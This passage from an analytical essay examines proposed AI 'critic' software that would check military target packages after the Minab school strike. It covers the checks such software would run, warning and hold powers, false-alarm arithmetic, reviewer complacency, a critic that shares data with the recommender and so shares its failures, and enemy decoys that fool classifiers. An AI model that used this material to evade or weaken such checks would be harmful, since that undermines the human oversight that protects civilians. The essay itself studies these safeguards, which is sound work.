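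Staff would still have to choose the population figures, and decide whether last month's observations describe next week.

### Evidence that the package omits

An analyst's package can be accurate and still leave out something that another part of the government knows. The critic would search other intelligence systems for anything that contradicts the package. At Minab, this search could have found the remarks an analyst logged in 2019.

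The program should search by location as well as by name and identification number, because a colleague may have recorded a remark under a different label. It would also need permission to read more than the analyst can. If the analyst isn't cleared to see the evidence, the program could report only that a relevant record exists and which office to contact.

According to Völkerrechtsblog, which cites The New York Times, officers who receive outdated target information are already expected to do a version of this search by consulting data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite images. A program could do this for every target without waiting for an officer to notice that the information is outdated.

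An AI critic cannot search a system it isn't connected to. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the target database, according to The Decoder. A new database may also contain outdated information. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that the outdated intelligence came from both the old database and the AI-powered platform that should eventually replace it.

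People would have to judge whether the missing evidence matters. An earlier remark about a new wall may be wrong, or the analyst may have had a good reason to leave it out.

### What the lawyer saw

The last check would compare the documents the lawyer received for the legal review with the evidence now available, which requires no legal reasoning. If the lawyer approved the strike on Monday and a new image arrived on Wednesday, the program would warn that the legal opinion predates the image. The lawyer would then decide whether the image changes the advice.

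This check requires only a list of documents and dates, so the legal advice can remain confidential. The list would show that the lawyer had received the image, but not that the lawyer had understood it.

The check matters more if software also helps with the legal work. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Maven drafts automated legal justifications. If a draft takes its facts from the same record as the nomination, it will repeat any error in that record, and a lawyer who reads only the draft may never see the contrary evidence.

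### Why proportionality is different

It is tempting to add a proportionality check, since the program would already have an estimate of civilian harm. In simplified form, the rule would be:

attack excessive if expected civilian harm > *k* × expected military advantage

Military advantage has no unit, and the law gives no value for *k*, so someone would have to choose the unit and the value, probably long before anyone nominated the target. That person would be making the commander's judgement in advance for every target, much as officials once set casualty limits for whole operations.

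The military advantage also depends on circumstances that the package may not contain. Eight expected casualties at the depot might be acceptable if its trucks will support an offensive tomorrow, but would be much harder to justify if the army had nine similar depots that nobody planned to attack.

A program could instead learn from thousands of past decisions, but it would then predict what commanders usually approve, which may differ from what the law allows. If commanders had approved too much, the program's standard would also be too lax. Past estimates would also be a poor guide to harm, since the military has rarely gone back to count the dead.

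A program that only reminds a commander of earlier decisions is easier to justify. If she refused a similar target last week because of the expected harm, she might want to know that before approving this one. The comparison would prompt her to think again, but she would still make the decision.

The critic can also check the facts that go into the judgement. It could warn whoever approved the attack that the collateral damage estimate has since risen, or that the objective behind the nomination has been dropped from the plan. It would help much less with overconfidence about what strikes achieve. Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders have confused speed and scale with military victory, and an accurate target package would not correct that.

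### A note, a question or a hold

A command could give the critic one of three powers. One is to add a warning note to the file while the nomination proceeds. This takes little effort and does no harm if the warning is wrong. But anyone can ignore a note, and staff may leave it out when they shorten the folder to a brief, so the note should go automatically to whoever approves the target.

If the critic flags a question, the nomination stops until someone answers in writing. The answer should cite evidence from outside the package, because "confirmed in the target database" only repeats the claim in doubt. A program could check whether an answer cites a new source, but a person would have to judge whether the source supports it. The written answers would also show investigators what the command knew, which might make officers more careful or make them reluctant to have an AI critic at all.

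With a hold, only a designated officer can let the nomination proceed, normally after someone has resolved the doubt. The alerts before Minab were close to a hold. Antena 3 reports that staff needed a high-ranking officer's approval to add a site with such an alert to the target list. Commanders set the alerts aside and gave that approval.

The strength of a hold therefore depends on how officers release it. If one commander can release 400 targets together, a hold is hardly stronger than a note. A stricter rule would require a separate decision and a written reason for each target, from someone who is not also responsible for producing enough targets.

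Holds take more staff time than notes or questions. Suppose the critic issues 400 notes, 60 questions and 10 holds on 1,000 nominations. If a note takes one minute to read, a question half an hour to answer and a hold two hours to resolve, the total is about 57 hours. If all 470 warnings were holds, it would be 940 hours. A command with limited staff might keep holds for strong evidence, such as a register that places a school inside the target's outline, and use notes or questions for age alone.

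Troops under fire would also need an exception, although it should rarely apply to a fixed site chosen weeks in advance.

These powers would apply to single targets before an attack. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, objects that the Pentagon is speeding up the path from data to strike without any rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. A critic's hold would not meet that objection, because it would apply to one nomination while the rest of the campaign continued.

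### What Central Command has changed

The most detailed public account of the changes made to the Maven Smart System after the Minab strike is a September 2026 Bloomberg report, which other outlets have summarised. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building has a military or civilian use.

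Central Command has also added more open-source intelligence to give analysts a clearer picture of civilian activity near targets. It has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. A person told Bloomberg that the new tools would "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target", according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

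These functions partly overlap with the checks on the identification and on signs of civilian use. The warnings about inconsistencies might also reveal evidence that a package omits, if Maven has access to it. None of the summaries mentions searching for sites missing from the no-strike list, testing population assumptions or checking what the lawyer saw.

They also leave the critic's power unclear. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and that commanders decide on strikes. That suggests a warning is only advisory, although Central Command's new procedures might require a response. It is also unclear whether the warnings appear only after an analyst has nominated a target. If they appear beside targets that Maven itself has ranked, the same platform both recommends and critiques targets, and it may use the same data for both.

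Maven also cannot correct outdated information in the official intelligence databases, according to The Yeshiva World. This protects the records from a program's mistakes, but a false entry will keep producing nominations until the responsible organisation changes it. 72news.ru, a Russian site relaying the same Bloomberg report via the news agency RIA Novosti, says some defence officials and experts privately consider the risk of another Minab still high.

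None of these accounts gives an error rate or describes a test. Albergotti's sources thought AI would be unlikely to make the mistake made at Minab. This is plausible for a program that compares every image and searches public listings, but it is a prediction. Völkerrechtsblog argues that commanders who rely on AI must check the system's reliability as well as the target, which would presumably apply to an AI critic too.

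The Pentagon is still working on faster ways to propose targets. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool that recommends targets. The more proposals such tools produce, the more work any critic will have.

### Running the critic on the depot

Suppose the analyst nominates the vehicle depot, and the package has already been through legal review. The critic examines each building inside the fence separately. For the college, which the package calls a workshop, its warnings might read as follows:

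| Check | Warning about the college | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Age and source | The only source for this building's use is a record from eight years ago. Two later documents in the package copy that record. | Question |
| Signs of civilian use | Last month's image shows a separate gate and people in the yard. A public map places a vocational college within 20 metres. | Hold |
| No-strike list | A register of colleges gives an address inside the fence. The no-strike list has no entry for it. | Hold |
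| Population | The worksheet counts nobody here. If the building is a college, the daytime estimate rises from eight to 188. | Question |
| Omitted evidence | No contradicting record found. Two intelligence systems were unavailable for this search. | Note |
| Legal review | The lawyer did not receive last month's image or the register. | Question |

The critic has not shown that the building is a college. The map could be out of date, and the college in the register might have closed years ago. But the map and the register are independent of the target database, and the image shows activity that a workshop doesn't easily explain. The analyst has good reason to order a new image on a weekday morning, or to ask an aid organisation that works in the town.

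If the answer confirms that civilians study there, staff give the college its own record and a no-strike entry, and planners remove it from the aim points. The lawyer reviews the new package. The collateral damage estimate now counts the students as people near the target. If the workshops next door remain on the list, the estimate may still be 188 by day. At night the college is empty and the estimate falls to two people, both at the clinic. The commander could then approve a night attack on the workshops, look for a smaller weapon or decide that the depot is not worth attacking.

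If the college had opened only last month, it might not be on the map or the register yet, and the newest image might have been taken before it opened. The critic could then point only to the age of the record and the possible effect on the estimate, which would justify a question but probably not a hold. None of the six checks covers the depot's fuel tanks, so the commander would also have to ask what else might explode.

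Until someone corrects the database, the next analyst who opens the depot's record will find the college listed as a workshop.

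## Whether an AI critic would prevent wrongful strikes

Whether an AI critic would prevent strikes like the one at Minab depends on more than its ability to find a missing college. The case for it rests on five premises:

1. Information from outside the target package can reveal many errors before a strike.
2. Software would find these errors more reliably than the present reviewers do.
3. Commanders would act on the warnings.
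4. Nobody would treat a package without warnings as cleared.
5. Commands would not spend the time saved on approving more targets.

The evidence is better for what software could find than for how a headquarters would respond.

### Errors that outside information can reveal

Belgrade and Minab both support the premise that available information can reveal a mistaken target. An intelligence report gave the embassy's correct address, and journalists identified the school from public sources. But the best-known errors may be unusually easy to detect, because investigators can prove a mistake most easily where public evidence exists. An ordinary house that analysts mistake for a militant headquarters is not on any register and looks like its neighbours from above.

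Other errors arise after the package is complete. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023) proposes software that would detect when forces tracking a hostile vehicle have mistakenly begun following a civilian one. Checking a package written the day before could not catch that mistake. Sometimes the information needed to catch an error does not exist anywhere. According to Marguiles's *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (2025), the Air Force's inspector general concluded that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the 2021 Kabul strike.

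The premise is only that many errors are detectable, and McNeal's figures suggest that misidentification causes most civilian casualties in pre-planned strikes. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021) drew on several thousand real incidents to sort civilian harm into three types of collateral damage and two of misidentification. Researchers could measure the share of errors that were detectable by going through the misidentified sites and counting how often a public source or another agency already had the correct information. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

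### Software and the present reviewers

RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) argues that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, could fill gaps in human attention that lead to civilian harm, if people use them judiciously. CNA makes a narrower case for software that looks for protective emblems. Many battlefield sensors use infrared, which makes coloured symbols such as a red cross harder to see, so the software could alert a crew that had missed one.

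Maven's accuracy in recognising objects fell from 60% to below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data cited by Military Times. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, though its confidence score was 90%. Such overconfidence would be a serious fault in a critic, because staff would want to use its confidence to decide which warnings justify holding a strike.

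Those figures are old and concern finding objects in images. Much of a critic's work is easier, because a program can compare coordinates with a list of schools, or notice an eight-year-old date, without recognising anything in a picture. The human standard was also low at Minab, where several reviews left the school's classification unchanged.

Woodcock and Dorsey argue that asking whether AI outperforms error-prone humans ignores the fact that people and software produce the outcome together. That seems right, and it suggests a better version of the premise, which is that reviewers who have a critic find more errors than reviewers who spend the same number of hours without one. A program could be more accurate than the reviewers on average and still add little if it mostly caught errors they would have caught anyway.

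### How many warnings would be right

Suppose analysts submit 1,000 nominations, of which five are wrong, and a critic catches 80% of the errors but wrongly flags 5% of the sound targets. It flags four of the five wrong nominations and about 50 of the 995 sound ones. Staff receive about 54 warnings, of which four, or about 7%, are right.

The general formula is:

share of warnings that are right = (*b* × *s*) ÷ [*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

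Here *b* is the share of nominations that are wrong (0.005), *s* is the share of errors that the critic catches (0.8) and *f* is the share of sound targets that it wrongly flags (0.05). The result depends heavily on how rare errors are and how often the critic flags sound targets:

| Wrong nominations in 1,000 | Sound targets wrongly flagged | Total warnings | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
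| 5 | 20% | 203 | 4 (2%) |
| 5 | 5% | 54 | 4 (7%) |
| 5 | 1% | 14 | 4 (29%) |
| 50 | 5% | 88 | 40 (46%) |

Engineers can usually reduce false alarms by making the program flag fewer nominations, but then it also misses more errors. The table assumes an 80% catch rate in every row, so its third row is optimistic.

An officer who works through the 54 warnings has about a 43% chance of finding that the first ten are all false alarms, and might then reasonably conclude that the program is useless. Yet the 54 flagged packages contain four of the five errors. At two hours each, staff could examine all of them in 108 hours, compared with 2,000 hours for all 1,000 nominations. Spending two hours on a warning can be justified even though most warnings are wrong, because the error it catches could be a strike on a school.

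### Whether commanders would act

Before Minab, senior commanders reportedly set aside the alerts about old records, and tolerating old records seems to have been a habit. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He said analysts routinely warned their superiors that records had gone years without review, but the leadership considered the level of maintenance acceptable. This is one person's allegation, but if it is accurate, an AI critic that repeated the analysts' warnings might get the same response.

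Those warnings covered many records and would have taken a lot of work to resolve. A critic's warning could identify one building and include last month's picture of it and a request for one new image. Such a warning would be harder to ignore and would take little work to answer. It would also create a record that the commander knew about the doubt.

Even so, a commander facing a deadline who dismisses all 54 warnings at once will be right in 50 cases. The number of wrongful strikes a critic prevents is the number of errors multiplied by the share it catches and by the share of correct warnings that commanders act on. With five errors, an 80% catch rate and commanders who act on half of the correct warnings, the critic prevents two wrongful strikes and three go ahead.

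### A package without warnings

In the same example, 946 nominations draw no warning, and one of them is wrong. The chance that any one of these nominations is wrong has fallen from 0.5% to about 0.1%, so the absence of a warning is evidence that a nomination is correct. This becomes a problem if the people who review the package afterwards look less carefully because there was no warning. Some Central Command staff had already relied on Maven in this way before Minab.

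Suppose that, without a critic, later reviewers would catch two of the five errors and miss three. If a critic caught four and the reviewers stopped checking, only one error would get through. But a critic that relied on the same database as the nomination might catch only one. If the reviewers had still stopped checking, four wrongful strikes would go ahead, one more than without the critic.

A critic does harm when people rely on it in place of reviewers who were better at finding errors. Its users might not notice, since most packages would carry no warning whether the critic was good or bad. Supervisors could keep testing the reviewers by putting packages with known errors into training exercises, suppressing the critic's warnings and seeing whether anyone finds the errors. If the reviewers' results get worse after the critic is introduced, that is a sign that they have begun to treat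 a missing warning as approval.

### Where the saved time goes

The AI assistant that saved 97% of staff time in an Army exercise, Scarlet Dragon, conserved "critical staff bandwidth for other tasks", according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The department did not name the tasks, which might include examining difficult sites more closely or developing more targets.

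The pace of the Iran campaign suggests how commanders might use the time AI saves. Admiral Cooper described the opening assault as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 American attack on Iraq, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

If a critic and its users together prevent four of every five wrongful strikes, a command that attacks 1,000 nominated targets makes one such mistake instead of five. If the command uses the time saved to attack 5,000 targets, it makes five mistakes again. If commanders act on only half of the correct warnings, three mistakes remain in every 1,000 strikes, and the total returns to five at about 1,670 targets. It would reach five sooner if the extra targets came from further down the list, where the records are probably worse.

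Counts from Somalia show how the number of strikes and the error rate can rise together. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which relays The Intercept's report, Airwars documented 64 alleged American strikes in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19 or so.

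Maven was used in Somalia to find objects, not to check analysts' work, so the figures do not measure how an AI critic would perform. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes shortly before by designating part of the country an "area of active hostilities." Strikes there previously had to meet a standard of near certainty, and the change could explain much of the rise.

A commander can avoid the problem by limiting the number of targets or by using the saved hours to recheck doubtful ones. Neither step requires AI, and software cannot make a commander take either one. This is probably the weakest of the five premises, because commands buy these tools partly to work faster.

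### When the same platform proposes and checks

Since Minab, Maven has both recommended targets and re-examined the intelligence behind them. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that the new functions had already caught some anomalies, but gave no number. A critic on the same platform can evidently detect some problems, such as conflicting dates. Its independence depends on whether it shares data, a model or an employer with whatever proposed the target.

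Shared data is the most serious problem because it produces the common-cause failure seen at Minab. Buying the critic from a different company doesn't help if it reads the same record as the program it checks.

An AI critic that uses the same model as the recommender can repeat its mistakes. Suppose the critic labels 95% of all buildings correctly, and the recommender has mislabelled five. If the two programs make unrelated mistakes, the critic will mislabel an average of 0.25 of those five. If both use the same model on the same images, the critic will probably get all five wrong, although its overall accuracy is still 95%. A buyer therefore learns little about the critic's independence from its overall accuracy, and needs to know its accuracy on the cases the recommender got wrong.

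A company that sells both the system that nominates targets and the critic that checks them has little commercial reason to publicise how often the two disagree. Officers judged by the number of targets they produce also have a reason to set a high threshold for the critic to object.

A command could restore much of the independence by taking these steps:

- The critic identifies each building from sources other than the target database.
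- It records its own identification before it receives the analyst's.
- A different team trains its model, using different examples.
- An office outside the targeting staff sets its thresholds and reports how often it disagrees with nominations.

An AI critic needs access to at least as much intelligence as the analyst has, so it should share the analyst's observations but reach its own conclusions. If a command can either use a different model or give the critic separate sources, but not both, separate sources are the better choice. The original model might find a college in a register of schools, but a different model would still miss it if it relied on the same old record.

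The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence built something close to this compromise. It developed a layer of civilian information for the maps that commands view in Maven, and a defence official told The Intercept that this gave civilians a "better layer of protection". The recommender's output and the civilian data appear on the same screen, but a separate office created the civilian model. That office has since shrunk to nine people, which makes it hard to keep the data current for every region.

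### Enemies who stage appearances

An enemy who knows what the AI critic checks for could paint a school sign on a workshop so that the critic flags it as protected. Armed groups already hide among civilians. CERL, a centre for ethics and law at the University of Pennsylvania, has asked how commanders should limit civilian harm when an enemy uses protected sites to shield its operations.

A Just Security article addresses a similar objection to software that recognises protective emblems. It concedes that an enemy may misuse emblems or corrupt the training data, but argues that one side's crimes neither authorise the other to attack indiscriminately nor end its duty to protect civilians. Evidence from before the conflict also deserves more weight, because an enemy can quickly put up a sign but cannot easily add a playground to satellite images from 2018.

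Signs of a military target can also be faked. UA.News' *US provides Saudi Arabia with AI targeting tool*, relaying a Deutsche Welle report, mentions that decoys may weaken a Maven-like system that American staff are helping Saudi Arabia use against the Houthis in Yemen. Someone could park a dummy missile launcher beside a clinic to make the attacker waste a missile or to provoke an attack that would outrage the public. If the critic combined all the evidence into a single score from civilian to military, the dummy would cancel out the signs of a clinic and the warning might never appear. The critic should report the civilian signs whatever else it finds, and leave people to weigh them.

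### When the critic becomes a target finder

Maven now helps analysts decide whether a nominated building is military or civilian, and such software can do the same for any building. An officer could run it on the no-strike list to find schools and clinics with army trucks outside.

Suppose a country has 10,000 protected sites, and enemy forces secretly use 20 of them. A target-finding program with the same accuracy as the critic in the earlier example would correctly flag 16 of these and wrongly flag 499 others, so only 3% of its flags would be correct. Each false alarm would lead someone to start building a case for attacking a site such as a school, whereas a false alarm from a critic takes up two hours of an analyst's time.

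The Department of War says the civilian layer in Maven can support targeting, artillery and intelligence work as well as civil affairs. The centre's staff also adapted it for "other operational warfighting purposes" besides reducing civilian harm. This may be benign, since the layer protects civilians only if the people who plan artillery fire can see it. But a detailed map of where civilians live and work is also useful to someone looking for unusual activity among them.

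Forces sometimes need to establish that an enemy has taken over a hospital, and the no-strike rules provide a procedure for it. To keep the critic out of that work, engineers could make it accept only the identification number of a finished nomination, with no option to search an area. It would return only reasons to doubt the proposed target, and the office that supervises it would log every request. Because software limits like these are easy to add or remove, a rule would also need to require them.

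### Whether using the check becomes a legal duty

No treaty mentions AI critics. The argument for a duty to use them starts from the verification rule in Article 57. Völkerrechtsblog cites the final report on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, prepared at the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The report held that commanders must set up an effective intelligence system and make sure their forces use the available technical means to identify targets properly. If a headquarters already has a program that searches school registers in a few minutes, that program seems to be one of those means.

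Just Security similarly calls emblem recognition an achievable first step that would not eliminate civilian harm. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of systems that propose targets into stages and examines how precautions could reduce false identifications at each. Marguiles cites scholarship on a duty of intelligence agencies to give attack planners sound and comprehensive information. Such a duty would place part of the burden on the agencies that own the records, which makes sense because a commander in the field cannot build a critic or repair a database.

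Other legal writers worry about the tools themselves. HCSS (2025), a Dutch research institute, accepts that AI decision support can sometimes help prevent violations of the law of war, but warns that it may reduce proportionality to arithmetic. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* is more critical. It describes a risk that such systems, marketed as faster and more accurate, become a "new guise of protection" while the law serves to justify destruction. On that view, if commanders had to run an AI critic, they could cite its review to defend a wrongful strike.

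Humanitarian organisations have focused on the people using the software. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. The ICRC blog article *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) argues that protecting civilian infrastructure depends less on technical performance than on legal discipline, transparency and human judgement. It also observes that AI changes what decision-makers can anticipate before an attack. This indirectly supports a duty, since the law judges commanders partly by what they should have known, and a commander with a good critic should have known more.

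Central Command appears not to have said publicly that it considers automated checks legally necessary. The British Ministry of Defence has published detailed guidance on the ethics of military AI but remarkably little on its legal aspects, according to Sari and Evans in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*.

Requiring a headquarters to answer every warning from an AI critic might divert analysts from better checks if nobody has tested the critic, or if it flags hundreds of sound targets. A military lawyer could also object that such a duty would penalise the forces that buy the best tools, and so discourage them from buying any. That objection is weaker, because what is feasible for a force has always depended on what it has.

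The law is probably best read as requiring verification but leaving the method open. An analyst who examined the depot's buildings using recent images and a school register would have met the duty without an AI critic. But a commander who switched off a tested critic to save an hour on a fixed site would find it very hard to explain why the check was not feasible.

### What a fair trial would measure

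Real errors are too rare to provide a quick test of a critic. At five errors per 1,000 nominations, a command would need 20,000 nominations to get 100 errors, and it would not learn which nominations were wrong until much later, if ever. A trial could instead use old target packages for sites that nobody plans to attack. Researchers would confirm what each building is, then plant errors in some packages, for example by relabelling a known school as a barracks.

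One group of reviewers would work with the critic and another would work the same total hours without it, because any extra attention to the packages would probably reveal some errors. Researchers would also have to restrict the critic to information available at the time. A critic tested on the Minab package today would find the school at once, since the strike made it famous.

The trial should report:

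- the share of planted errors that each group catches, with a separate figure for errors that the proposing software made itself
- the share of sound targets that the critic wrongly flags
- how often commanders act on a correct warning, and how often they release a group of warnings together
- whether reviewers find fewer errors in packages without warnings
- how many targets the command approves, and the time spent on each.

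A trial of this kind could test everything except how many civilians are harmed. To measure that, commands would have to compare operations with and without the critic and then investigate on the ground.

No army appears to have published such a trial. The Scarlet Dragon result covers only the time saved. The report that Maven has caught anomalies since Minab comes from one unnamed person and doesn't give the number of false alarms, so it doesn't show whether Maven is a good critic. Human Rights Watch adds that traditional testing, such as formal methods and simulations, can assess AI systems only partially. That is a reason to keep measuring them after deployment.

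Measuring harm would be difficult at present. In May 2026, Admiral Cooper told Congress that he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from the Iran campaign, in which the military had used 13,629 munitions. He also said the military had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran.

A study commissioned by the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence concluded that large wars may require estimates of harm for a whole campaign instead of investigations of each incident. Such estimates would show whether a campaign became less harmful overall, but they could not connect a particular death to a warning that a commander had dismissed. The tests with planted errors require neither estimates nor investigations of harm, and a command could run them during its next exercise.
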